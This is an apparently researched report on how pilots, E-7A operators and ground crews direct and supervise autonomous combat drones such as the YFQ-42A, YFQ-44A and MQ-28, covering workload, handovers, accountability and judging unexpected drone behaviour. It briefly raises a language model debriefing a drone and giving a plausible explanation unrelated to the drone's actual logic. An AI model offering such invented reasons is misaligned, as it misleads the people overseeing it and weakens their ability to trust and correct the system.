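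An F-22 pilot first directed one of the new drones in October 2026, giving high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A. FQ-42As had flown alongside crewed fighters in September, but *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described actual teaming trials as still to come, since aircraft can fly in formation without working as a team. According to Airforce Technology, the October flight did include teamwork, but the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or combat tasks the drone performed or which company's software it used.

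| Announced or flown | Crewed aircraft | Drones | What the pilot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 | One MQ-20 | Directed a hypothetical mission from a tablet |
| February 2026 | F-22 | One MQ-20 | Ordered manoeuvres, waypoints, patrols and simulated engagements |
| May 2026 | F-35 | One MQ-20 | Controlled the drone through a satellite link |
| October 2026 | F-22 | One YFQ-44A | Gave high-level orders for manoeuvres and simulated combat |

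In all four, one pilot directed one drone. They are good evidence that the two-way connection between the cockpit and the drone works. They show little about how much attention the pilot had left, because public accounts don't include workload scores, a count of orders or a record of mistakes.

### The Eglin test

A test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida did set out to study the pilot. The base has two XQ-58s, which are roughly the size of the new drones. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot in Eglin's flight test squadron, described the work at a conference that Aerospace America covered. The team began with basic navigation and safety checks, then had one drone at a time intercept a single opponent from beyond visual range. Some of the software followed fixed rules, and some had learned its tactics by trial and error.

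The next step was a two-against-two fight beyond visual range, in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two software-controlled XQ-58s. Its main purpose was to understand pilots' workload and situation awareness when they manage several autonomous aircraft as well as their own. The drones had to ask permission before each simulated shot.

The team made recommendations for the cockpit interface, including how best to display the software's status (what a drone is doing now) and intent (what it will do next). These correspond to the perceiving and projecting levels of situation awareness, so pilots apparently needed help with more than finding their drones on a map. McMullen also said that creating the software had been easier than connecting it to older aircraft and datalinks. A slow or unreliable link leaves the pilot waiting to learn whether an order got through.

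This is probably the 2025 flight in which, by Hodges' account, each pilot controlled two drones, since it involved the same types of aircraft in the same state. If both pilots used the same two XQ-58s, they must have shared them or taken turns. The published accounts do not settle how many drones one pilot was directing at any moment, and they also leave out:

- how many pilots took part, and how many times they flew
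- how the team measured workload and situation awareness, and the scores
- how many orders each pilot gave, and how long each one took
- whether the second crew member in the F-15E handled the drones

Hodges' claim that the flight reduced workload also needs a comparison. Two drones that fly themselves are surely less work than two that a pilot has to steer. But a squadron deciding whether to take them into combat would care more about whether they are less work than having no drones. They might be, if the drones find enemies that the pilot would otherwise have to search for. Something like this happened in the Apache study, where gunners rated their work slightly easier with a drone, although observers saw them missing radio calls.

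### Contracts and numbers

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both drones on 16 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. The same day, it chose six companies to compete to supply the mission autonomy, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, received money for the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

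Some pilots who test drones in 2026 will learn to trust software that the Air Force may not choose. The contracts give companies a strong reason to listen to pilots, because the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that fits pilots' needs and feedback. Companies should therefore fix many irritating faults quickly. But the contracts could also reward software that is pleasant to use over software that interrupts pilots to warn that it may be wrong, unless the feedback includes how often pilots were right to trust it.

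In June, the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 drones by the end of the decade. By October, its plan had grown to 1,000 drones in all, with 500 ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov. It asked Congress for $1.4 billion for research and testing and $1.1 billion for purchases in the 2027 budget. The House passed a defence bill that would cut the research money by nearly $137 million, about a tenth, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

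### The Experimental Operations Unit

The Experimental Operations Unit, based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, began with two officers, an F-35 pilot and Jensen, who had flown remotely piloted aircraft. Jensen estimates that new equipment normally takes 10 to 15 years to reach combat units, and he wants to cut that to two or three. His unit therefore develops tactics while the companies are still testing the aircraft. At Edwards, its members ran a series of YFQ-44A flights without engineers or test pilots at the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

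In the summer of 2026, the unit flew the drones from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, alongside crewed aircraft and in simulated combat. Much of the published detail is about running the drones from a simple base. Anduril says that maintainers and operators learned the job within a week and that one maintainer could prepare a drone for its next flight. These results matter for the cost of a large fleet but provide little evidence about the pilot in the air.

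Jensen also wants pilots to be able to question a drone after a mission, as they would a human wingman. When the unit first tried debriefing the software, engineers had to search through code, which was too slow for a pilots' meeting. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing a tool called ARCADE to solve this. A team member explains in *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* that pilots could ask about a drone's mission data as if its pilot were in the room.

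Jensen imagines a large language model explaining a drone's actions. This would help pilots learn how the drone tends to behave, provided that the explanations are based on the commands and logic that the drone recorded. But a language model can also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what the drone did, and a pilot who believed it would trust the drone more while understanding it less.

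### How many drones one pilot will direct

The Air Force wants about 1,000 drones to go with 500 crewed fighters, New Atlas reports, or two per fighter. That ratio is for buying aircraft and does not establish that one pilot can direct two drones in combat. At two drones per fighter, 500 drones would need 250 fighters whose pilots are trained to direct them.

Epperson told the panel that people first pictured a normal four-aircraft formation with one crewed fighter and three drones. He warned against building tactics around that picture, because he expects drones to move between pilots during a mission. The Air Force is using wargames, in which officers play out a battle against an imagined enemy, to find the right mix of crewed aircraft and drones. A wargame can show that a force with more drones wins more often, but not that pilots would have time to direct them, unless its rules limit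 how quickly a pilot can give orders.

Supporters of higher ratios of drones to pilots expect better software to reduce the work. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who helps manage the drones for Air Combat Command, argues that broad orders let one person manage several aircraft and concentrate on judgment. Jensen thinks the burden will fall as autonomy improves, much as automation has made other tasks easier. Ground crews also help the pilot by launching the drones, and other controllers can watch over them on the way.

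Doubters can cite the same officers. Jensen told the panel that the mental effort of managing the drones is "quite high" at present. According to Trevithick, Lieutenant General Cropsey was still worried about it in December 2026, when he said that the Air Force would collect data from every available sensor and then have to make sense of it for one person. The drones add to that data. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes an earlier Mitchell Institute report that made trust a condition for the whole idea. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has flown with the drones argues that the Air Force should include the operator's available attention when it calculates the risk of a task.

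The earlier fan-out example used invented figures of 20 seconds per drone and a third of the pilot's time to spare. By that rough estimate, two drones take 40 seconds of every 120, so each must manage alone for 100 seconds. That rises to 160 seconds with three drones and 280 with five. Two aircraft approaching each other at 600 miles per hour each get about 33 miles closer in 100 seconds. A drone might easily go that long without help on patrol, but perhaps not in a fight.

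Averages also leave out what happens after a loss. If four fighter pilots direct two drones each and the enemy shoots down one fighter but none of the drones, the three remaining pilots have eight drones to direct, so two of them have three each. Their work increases just as the battle is going badly. The extra drones could instead continue with their last orders, which would demand less of the pilots' attention, but those orders may no longer suit the battle.

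The public tests do not reach these conditions. The F-22 and F-35 pilots each directed one drone, and the most that any fighter pilot has been reported to direct from the air is two, at Eglin. The buying plan also calls for two, so it is not obviously unrealistic, but a pilot who manages two drones in a planned test could still lose track of them in combat. The case for higher ratios rests on simulation, expected software improvements and the hope that drones will coordinate among themselves.

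The next evidence may come from Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew there from Nevada in early December 2026. In the new drones' first exercise with a large force, they are to join older and newer crewed fighters in a practice attack on enemy air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that the exercise would be small, and that lessons about trust would be as valuable as finding out whether the radio and the buttons work. The most useful trial of how many drones a pilot can direct would have the same pilots fly the same mission with no drones, one drone and two, while observers count what the pilots miss.

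## Drones directed by someone other than the fighter pilot

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct the drones, though they may have less time for it than anyone else in an air battle. An operator aboard a radar aircraft, a second crew member in the fighter or an operator on the ground could do it instead, and should have more attention to spare than a lone pilot because they wouldn't also be flying. But orders also have to reach the drone, the person giving them has to understand the fight, and someone has to be responsible for the result.

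### An operator aboard a radar aircraft

Australia has tested this with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a jet drone that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force and that first flew in 2021. The crew of an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar, directed the drone. Two pilots fly the E-7A while operators in the cabin watch the radar picture and direct other aircraft.

In a demonstration at the Woomera range in South Australia, one operator aboard an E-7A in flight took control of two MQ-28 drones on a mission against an airborne target, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). Boeing (2025) adds that the operator also controlled a third, simulated drone. The drones practised flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them.

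The simulated drone provides no evidence about radio links, but it adds to the operator's workload because it needs orders and checking much as a real one does. The operator was directing one more drone than any fighter pilot has publicly been reported to direct from the air. Neither Boeing nor the department published a workload score or a count of orders, or said whether the operator was also directing crewed aircraft. In the earlier fan-out example, a person with nothing else to do could direct seven patrolling drones, but an E-7A operator who spends half the time on other aircraft could direct three, only one more than the fighter pilot's two.

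Air battle managers, the specialists who direct aircraft from radar screens, already have considerable other work. In 2023, growing workforce demands led the Royal Australian Air Force to test whether enlisted personnel could do the job alongside officers (Australian Department of Defence, 2023). Two corporals took the 14-week basic course for the trial. Drones would add to the demand for air battle managers. However, an overloaded operator in an E-7A can pass a drone to a colleague at the next screen, which a pilot alone in a cockpit cannot do.

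Glen Ferguson, who runs Boeing's MQ-28 programme, called the June test a first step towards building partners' software and communications into the E-7A, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test*. This suggests the drone controls were not yet part of the aircraft's own system. If so, the test showed little about managing drones on the same screens as everything else.

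### Who gave which order in the missile test

On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone over Woomera with an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. An E-7A and a two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took part. Boeing (2025) describes the division of work:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Took charge of the MQ-28 in the air, with oversight of safety and the engagement | An operator aboard the E-7A |
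| Identified and tracked the target | The F/A-18F |
| Shared the targeting data | All three aircraft, by datalink |
| Moved into a firing position | The MQ-28 |
| Authorised the shot | The E-7A |
| Fired the missile | The MQ-28 |

The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the drone fired the missile and destroyed the target while working with an E-7A, but does not identify who authorised the shot. Boeing says the E-7A authorised it, without naming a role. The operator in charge of the drone most likely gave the authorisation.

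By Boeing's own account, a crewed fighter found the target in the test, someone in another crewed aircraft approved the attack, and the drone's software handled the steps in between. DARPA wanted a similar division of work from its dogfighting programme, with people choosing targets and software manoeuvring. Boeing nonetheless presented the test as proof of "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities".

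The person who approved the shot was not one of the people who identified the target. If the Super Hornet's crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the E-7A operator might have approved the attack in good faith. The operator could have caught the mistake if the E-7A's own radar had also tracked the target and helped identify it, but Boeing does not say whether it did. If it did not, all three aircraft would have been relying on a single identification, much as the Patriot operators all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile.

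A test on a range cannot show much about this problem, because everyone there expects the target to be a valid one. The test also does not show what the Super Hornet's crew could have done if they had changed their minds after the authorisation. They were flying in formation with the drone and had found the target themselves, yet Boeing does not say that they could stop the shot. If they had to ask the E-7A to stop it, a few seconds on the radio could have been too long.

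### A second seat in the fighter

A second crew member could direct the drones from much closer and talk to the pilot without a radio. Analysts most often associate this idea with China because of the J-20S, a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter.

The state-owned company AVIC, which makes the J-20S, displayed a mock-up of the aircraft at the Zhuhai air show in 2024, and a J-20S led a formation over Beijing at the military parade of 3 September 2025. According to Janes, AVIC told the state-owned newspaper Global Times that the J-20S has improved "tactical" command and control. A Chinese commentator who cites AVIC goes further in Airforce Technology's *China declassifies world first fifth generation stealth fighter variant*, saying the aircraft can guide drones to strike targets.

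Accounts of what the J-20S's rear-seat pilot does are mostly inference. *The Rapid Evolution of China’s Air Power* (Aita, 2025) describes a concept in which artificial intelligence helps that pilot process information and control several drones in real time. Aita, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, sees the parade as a sign that this is becoming a reality. But his evidence is the parade, official briefings and Chinese media, and he does not describe a flight in which a J-20S crew directed a drone. Not all Chinese experts are certain about the role. In DefenseMirror's *China Debuts “World’s First” Twin Seater Stealth Jet, J-20S*, one calls the second pilot an extra mission commander, while another, Fu Qianshao, discusses commanding drones only in terms of what the jet would be "if it does have the ability".

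More detail is available about the J-16, an older Chinese two-seat fighter. Major Joshua Campbell, a US Air Force weapon systems officer (the back-seater who runs sensors and weapons in an F-15E), studied Chinese air power for a year. In TWZ's *USAF Should Look At China’s Future Multi-Crew Fighter Model For F-15EX*, he describes a 2024 article from a Chinese state-owned outlet. In that article, the J-16's back-seater changes from weapons controller to "air mission commanding officer" and directs other aircraft and several drones. Chinese state television has shown what it claims are drones attacking under J-16 command. Campbell warns that the training may be scripted or the role only a plan. He adds that analysts doubt the footage matches what China's air force can do.

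Campbell also describes a paper from about 2021 by Wang Danjing and Liu Ying of the Air Force Command College in Beijing, which makes the clearest Chinese argument for the second seat. They cite American research showing that workload and performance are not linearly related, so a pilot might cope with several added tasks and then do much worse with one more. Wang and Liu recommend pairing two fighters. The crew of a two-seater controls the drones, while the pilot of a single-seater stands guard and attacks. This keeps drone control from taking any of the single-seater pilot's attention, but it requires three people. Campbell does not report any trial supporting the proposal.

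Campbell wants the US Air Force to fill the rear seat of its new F-15EX. When he wrote, it planned to leave that seat empty. He has a professional interest, since he holds the job he is recommending, but his basic reasoning is sound. However, a back-seater usually has other work to do. Apache gunners don't have to fly either, yet some of them missed radio calls in the Army's 2007 drone simulations. A weapon systems officer who managed drones as an extra duty could have the same trouble. One who managed only drones would have more time for them, but the pilot would have to take back the sensors and weapons.

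Another possibility is to put a different specialist in the seat. In 2024 Major Aaron Eshkenazi, an F-15EX test pilot, mentioned a weapon systems officer, a cyber specialist and an air battle manager as options (Newdick, 2026, *F-15EX And Ghost Bat Team Up Over Pacific During Valiant Shield*). An air battle manager would have the E-7A operator's training, but would have to use it while the aircraft turns hard and may be under fire.

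An F-15EX flew alongside an MQ-28 over the Philippine Sea during the Valiant Shield exercise in mid-2026. Newdick, a staff writer at TWZ, calls the pairing an important step but says it is not known whether the two aircraft were connected. They may have flown together only for photographs.

Responsibility is easier to trace in a two-seater than in the Woomera test. Two people in one cockpit can agree before a shot, and one can object at once if the other makes a mistake. But the arrangement puts two lives at risk, and it isn't available to every force, since the F-22 and the F-35 have only one seat.

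### An operator on the ground

In February 2026 an operator on the ground directed a YFQ-42A drone for more than four hours. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), the team switched on the mission autonomy software from a ground console, and the operator then sent commands directly to the drone. The software was Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX.

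RTX (2026), apparently describing the same flight, also says that the test paired uncrewed aircraft with crewed fighters. General Atomics does not mention any fighters, and neither company says that fighter pilots gave the drone orders.

General Atomics reports that the drone followed its instructions "with high accuracy" but gives no figures. The four-hour flight gave software faults time to appear. It also lasted as long as the shift in the earlier boredom study, in which people became less able to keep their attention on the task. Neither company reported how often the operator sent a command or how alert the operator stayed. One person directed one drone, so the flight saved no operators compared with an older remotely piloted aircraft. Making a case for ground control would require repeating the test with several drones.

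Ground operators should still have the most attention to spare, because they are not under physical strain, can work in shifts, and can hand over to someone else if they get tired. Their weak point is the communications link to the drones.

The Earth's curvature limits how far a direct radio signal can travel. A standard approximation for the maximum distance in kilometres is:

Distance = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

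Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. The limit is about 400 kilometres between a ground antenna at 10 metres and a drone at 9,000 metres, and about 780 kilometres between that drone and a radar aircraft at the same height. Hills, weak transmitters and jamming reduce these distances. The MQ-28 has a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (about 3,700 kilometres), according to Military Times' *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut* (2026), so a drone like it could fly far beyond the direct reach of one ground station.

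Satellites can extend the range of the link. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second to reach the drone and return, which matters little for an order to patrol. Losing the signal is more dangerous, because the drone then has only its earlier orders to follow.

The ground station also has to keep working. At Valiant Shield, the MQ-28 flew from Rota, a small island in the western Pacific. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel White, whose unit supported the operation, told Tran in *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026* that the ground control unit needed electrical power, generating that power required fuel, and the operators needed communications to plan. An enemy who could not find the drone might therefore attack the generator. The E-7A can communicate with a nearby drone without a ground station, but it is a large aircraft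 that needs protection itself, which is one reason Australia wants MQ-28s to fly with it.

A ground operator would be easy to hold responsible on paper, because one person sends the commands and the console can record them. But that person may know the fight only through the drone's sensors and other people's reports. Nearby fighter crews might know more but have no control over the drone. According to Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026*, the US Department of the Air Force has committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all critical decisions. That human could be any of these people, so the commitment does not settle who should answer for the result.

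### Passing the drone from one person to another

Different people could direct a drone during a single mission. Ferguson describes a typical MQ-28 flight in which an operator handles the launch and then hands the drone to the crew of an E-7A, F-35A or F/A-18F, who give it a task. Campbell suggests that an F-15EX flying between the bases and the front could take command of drones and transfer them to fighters farther forward.

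This would put the ground operator in charge during the long, quiet flight out and someone closer in charge during the fight. Before giving an order after a handover, the new person would have to learn where the drone is, how much fuel it has, what it was told to do and what it may do without asking. Context recovery is hardest at this point because the new person has not been following the drone at all.

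Two people could also each believe that the other is in charge. In Boeing's account of the missile test, one operator took "custodianship" of the drone while the others contributed information. A rule like this could sensibly prevent the confusion, but it would also need to name a successor in case that operator loses the link or the E-7A has to retreat.

### How to compare the arrangements

No published account of these flights compares two control arrangements on the same mission. In the December missile test, the E-7A and the Super Hornet did different jobs. Valiant Shield included the MQ-28, single-seat F-35s, a two-seat F-15EX and a ground control unit, but the public reports do not identify who directed the drone in each sortie. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing has been doing laboratory work to keep drones from sharply increasing fighter crews' workload, but FlightGlobal's coverage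 includes no results from Boeing.

The test at Eglin came closest to comparing a second crew member with a lone pilot, since a two-seat F-15E and a single-seat F-16 both worked with XQ-58 drones. If the F-15E's back-seater directed the drones, the team may already have data for this comparison. The quickest way to learn more would be for the team to publish who gave the orders in each aircraft and what each person missed.

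A proper comparison could start in linked simulators. Crews would fly the same mission with the same drones and software, directed in turn by a lone pilot, a back-seater, an E-7A operator and a ground operator. The sequence would vary between crews so that practice did not favour one arrangement. Observers would record how long each person took to give the right command after something changed, and what they missed in their other duties. Some runs would include a friendly aircraft wrongly marked as hostile, to see who catches the error. In others, the organisers would cut the link partway through.

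A two-seat fighter will probably do better than a single-seat one partly because it carries an extra person, who might be more useful in an E-7A or on the ground. A fair test therefore compares a two-seat fighter with a single-seat fighter that has one helper elsewhere. If the helper elsewhere did better until the link failed, the choice would depend on how much jamming the air force expects, and the pilot would need enough practice to take back control of the drones. If the back-seater did better even when the link worked well, that would be a strong reason to build more two-seat fighters.

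## Judging an autonomous aircraft that does something unexpected

A drone will sooner or later do something unexpected, whoever directs it. Major Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, wrote about this problem in War on the Rocks in September 2026. He was the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A, and now works on the staff of Air Combat Command. The hardest part of testing for him, harder than fixing errors at high speed, came when a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler", supervising an aircraft that software was flying.

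### The wrong turn

On the first live flight of the autonomy software, the drone had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a defined area on the map. The software had to work out which way to turn to stay inside, and it made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He took over and ordered a heading that the team had chosen before the flight. He wanted to reduce the chance that the drone would next turn in an unexpected direction and hit another aircraft. An expert on the system was on call throughout.

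Search says a human pilot would have managed the task by using common sense and training. An ordinary autopilot would also have managed it easily, because it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. The team would have known which way it would turn, and could have treated any other turn as a fault. Search's drone worked out its own solution from the data it received. Several turns might have kept it inside the area, so an unexpected turn could have been a mistake or just one the team hadn't thought of.

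On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was a new design for this drone. Nobody would want a supervisor to wait and see whether a surprise like that turned out well. Search's advice therefore suits mission autonomy, where a strange route may be a good one, much better than flight autonomy, where strange behaviour is almost always a fault. From a distance, a supervisor may not be able to tell which of the two caused the unexpected behaviour.

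### Smart or broken

Air Force training and procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a problem. Crews assume a malfunction and fix it, or keep the aircraft within limits they have ranked by importance. Search wants operators to expect surprises and judge them on their merits. Otherwise, he thinks, in the stress of combat they will reject anything they don't understand, and the Air Force will have paid billions for "just another drone".

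A 2022 Mitchell Institute paper by Heather Penney instead emphasized that drones should do "what's needed and expected", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*. The two positions are compatible if the drone achieves the results the pilot expects by surprising methods.

The one surprise Search describes from a real flight was bad. His example of a good one, a drone that saves a pilot's life by distracting an opponent, is hypothetical. He doesn't describe a flight in which he wanted to stop the drone and was later glad that he hadn't, which is the most important evidence missing from his case. His case depends on what the software will do as its tasks get harder. Stassis reports that by November 2026 the drones had progressed to tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Those tactics leave more room for both clever and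 dangerous surprises.

His intervention also shows why good surprises are hard to identify. Once he had ordered the new heading, nobody could tell whether the software would have corrected itself. If supervisors override every surprise, they never learn how many were harmless. Engineers could recover some of this information by feeding the recorded flight data into a simulator and letting the software finish the turn.

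### A manual for commanding agents

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for collaborative combat aircraft, and Air Force headquarters is changing its wider flying rules to include these drones. Search, who has reviewed the drafts, says that no guidance yet teaches operators to tell an unexpected but smart action from a fault, and that existing manuals teach them only to approve or veto actions based on pre-programmed rules. He does not quote the drafts, so readers have to rely on his account of what they lack.

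He proposes an "agent manual" that covers the job of supervising autonomous software, whichever aircraft the software is flying. The Air Force already has manuals of this kind for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air. He rejects leaving the matter to senior leaders, because the people who fight should define what is useful. Telling pilots to "expect the unexpected" would be too vague, and a Pentagon directive is the wrong place for such fine detail. His manual would rate the risk of a task using:

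- **Difficulty for the software.** A person who has spent 20 years supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle with a stealth bomber's mission. Software may find the change of mission easier than a change in the shape of its area. Search therefore wants to rate tasks such as avoiding a boundary or timing a weapon release, and to compare the conditions expected that day with those in training.
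- **Probability.** Simulators would show how reliably the software does each task in different conditions, in the form of a heat map.
- **The operator's spare attention.** A task becomes riskier when the drone needs more orders than the operator has time to give. Search says that he could land only one drone at a time with a joystick, but that one person could manage "potentially hundreds" on patrols in fixed areas.

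One manual could cover several aircraft because the Air Force is building a common standard for mission autonomy (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms*). The companies could share the manual's categories, but each would need its own probabilities because the standard is meant to let competing companies' software run on the same drones.

### A drone cuts the corner

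Search describes a routine combat patrol in which one corner of the area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route with little thought, but the software might stop following the boundary and cut the corner to cover more ground. He does not say whether the shortcut stays inside the new boundary. Suppose the supervising pilot can't tell either, because the drone has turned towards the closed corner and may still turn away before reaching it.

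Under the old rule, the pilot treats unexpected behavior as a malfunction and sends the drone to a safe heading. This keeps it out of the corner but leaves a gap in the patrol until the pilot has time to give it a new route. Search says that a fix after the flight would require an Air Force-level change or an amendment to that aircraft's manual, or it would not happen at all.

Under the proposed rule, the crew would look up the task before the flight. Search gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 patrols in which a corner closes. In 100 of them, the drone makes a turn that pilots do not expect. It finds a shorter, permitted route in 80 of those and enters the closed corner in the other 20. It never enters the corner without first making an unexpected turn.

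The drone therefore fails on 2 per cent of patrols, but once a pilot sees an unexpected turn, the chance of failure is 20 per cent. A manual that listed only the first figure would make the pilot far too confident. Patriot crews in 2003 also had a system whose error rate was low overall but much higher once an alarm appeared.

The pilot also has to weigh the cost of each mistake. Overriding the drone costs a gap in the patrol, whether or not the drone was right. Letting it continue costs nothing if it was right and an intrusion into the corner if it was wrong. The pilot should let it continue when:

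Chance of a fault < cost of a gap / cost of an intrusion

If the corner is closed because of bad weather, an intrusion might be four times as bad as a gap, so the limit is 25 per cent and the pilot should let the drone continue. If friendly aircraft are using the corner, an intrusion might be 100 times as bad, so the limit falls to 1 per cent and the pilot should override the same turn.

The right response also depends on how much attention the operator can spare. An operator on the ground who is watching one drone can wait 15 seconds for more evidence, while a drone flying at 480 miles per hour covers two miles. Search describes a fighter pilot chasing an enemy at full speed who can give an order only once every five minutes. The drone covers 40 miles in that time, so this pilot can't wait for more evidence and should override sooner or set narrower limits before the chase.

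### Where the probabilities would come from

Pilots would need the manual most in conditions that the software had not been trained on, but it would also be least reliable then. Search accepts that even ten thousand years of perfect training data would not prevent an error if the latest update had a bug. He also warns that sensors may give worse data in combat than in training.

Live flights could not fill the gap quickly. To be 95 per cent confident that a task fails less than once in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. If the software changed every six weeks, they would have to make about seven flawless attempts a day at every task, in every condition that mattered. Most of the figures would therefore have to come from simulators or older versions of the software. According to EDR Magazine's *GA-ASI marks another aviation first with YFQ-42A CCA flight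 testing*, General Atomics trained the YFQ-42A's autonomy core during more than five years of flights on the MQ-20. That experience is useful, but it can't reveal every problem specific to the new drone.

A competent enemy makes prediction even harder by looking for conditions that the software handles badly. The failure rate on past patrols is a poor guide to how often the software will fail against an opponent who has studied those patrols.

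Comparing the day's conditions with those in training, as Search suggests, helps even when nobody can calculate a probability, because it would at least warn the pilot that the figures do not apply. It would be more honest to leave those entries in the manual blank and tell pilots to treat a blank as a reason for tight limits. Otherwise, a pilot could easily mistake an estimate for a measurement.

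It is better to find the surprises that such a manual should cover in testing than in combat. After the April crash, Colonel Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response supported the Air Force's choice to accept more risk in testing to have less in operations.

### Deciding in seconds

Pilots won't do the calculation above during a fight, and Search doesn't expect them to. He wants instructors to use the manual's categories to teach operators to make "instinctual decisions". The arithmetic would happen before the flight, and the pilot would remember a simple rule, such as letting the drone take shortcuts near bad weather but not near friendly aircraft.

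Even a simple rule requires the pilot to notice the turn, remember why the corner is closed and recognise which rule applies. Displaying the drone's planned route could remove much of that work. If the route avoids the corner, the pilot doesn't need a probability, as long as the drone follows its plan. The team at Eglin recommended displaying what a drone will do next, which is probably a cheaper improvement than a new manual.

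A simulator trial could test whether the manual helps pilots. Organisers would include both useful surprises and faults, and count how often pilots overrode the useful surprises and tolerated the faults. Pilots who override everything catch every fault they notice, so pilots with the manual would have to allow enough useful surprises to make up for any extra faults they let through. Search does not report such a trial.

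### The duty to foresee effects

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) argues that drone wingmen bear directly on this duty, because they are designed to give pilots extra seconds before a strike. A commander who tolerates unexpected behavior from a drone could seem to neglect the duty, but a pilot who spends those seconds working out whether the drone is broken has less time for precautions.

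Commanders have never foreseen every move their subordinates make, so they give an order and rely on the subordinate's training and sense. Search points out that the leader of a human wingman can appeal to what "a reasonable person would assume", but this does not work with software. The commander of a drone therefore has to build more of that common sense into the drone's limits.

Search would leave target selection and the use of weapons to people, so the surprises he has in mind mostly concern how a drone flies. But a route can also have serious effects if the drone crosses a busy civilian air route or draws missile fire over a town. A commander can tolerate an unexpected path if the limits already rule out such effects. A surprise outside the limits is a fault, even if it seems clever. The remaining danger is an effect that nobody thought to rule out, which the probability of staying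 within the limits would not account for.

Stating the risk in advance could also make a commander more accountable. An officer who has read that a drone enters a forbidden area on one patrol in 50 has foreseen the risk, and can't later call such an entry a freak malfunction. Search wants the manual to define operators' responsibility as conditions change, but he doesn't explain how they would share that responsibility with the people who approved the figures or wrote the software.

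### Learning from the debrief

Pilots already have a method for judging surprises after a flight. Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot, explains it in the Mitchell Institute's *CCA and Pilots*, a podcast recorded before the new drones had flown. The crew establishes what happened and finds where it diverged from the plan. They then ask why it diverged and whether the divergence was appropriate, as it sometimes is. The plan itself may have been bad.

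Mike Benitez, a former F-15E weapon systems officer who now works for Shield AI, sorts human errors into perception, decision and action, and says that his company thinks about mission autonomy in almost the same way. A crew could use the same categories for the drone that cut the corner:

- **Perception:** the drone never received the new boundary, so the team should check the datalink.
- **Decision:** it had the boundary but chose a route through the corner, so engineers should change the mission autonomy.
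- **Action:** it planned a permitted route and then drifted off it, so the fault is probably in the flight autonomy.

If a drone turned unexpectedly but its new route was permitted and covered more ground, the drone was right and the pilot has something to learn. The cause may also lie well before the turn. Benitez says that when a mission goes wrong, the decisive mistake may have come more than five minutes earlier.

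MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave the Experimental Operations Unit a prototype of ARCADE, its tool for questioning a drone after a mission, for testing in July 2026. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the ARCADE team, says pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but that the tool could save a lot of time when a debrief raises dozens of questions.

ARCADE grew out of research described in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025). A person and a software agent build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The person then reviews video from both points of view, with marks on the timeline where the agent's behaviour changed, and asks a language model questions. The model cannot see the video and answers from a written description of the mission and a log of events. If the agent keeps chopping wood when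 there is already enough, for example, the person can ask which phase of its plan the agent was in.

That question has a definite answer because one of the agents follows a decision tree, a set of branching rules, and the log records which branch it took. Search describes software whose behaviour comes from a trained model. A log of such software can record the data it received and what the drone did without recording a reason, so any reason a language model gives would be a guess. Benitez describes a Shield AI tool that lets users inspect the drone's branching rules and the messages between drones, so the reliability of an explanation will depend partly on which company's software the drone runs.

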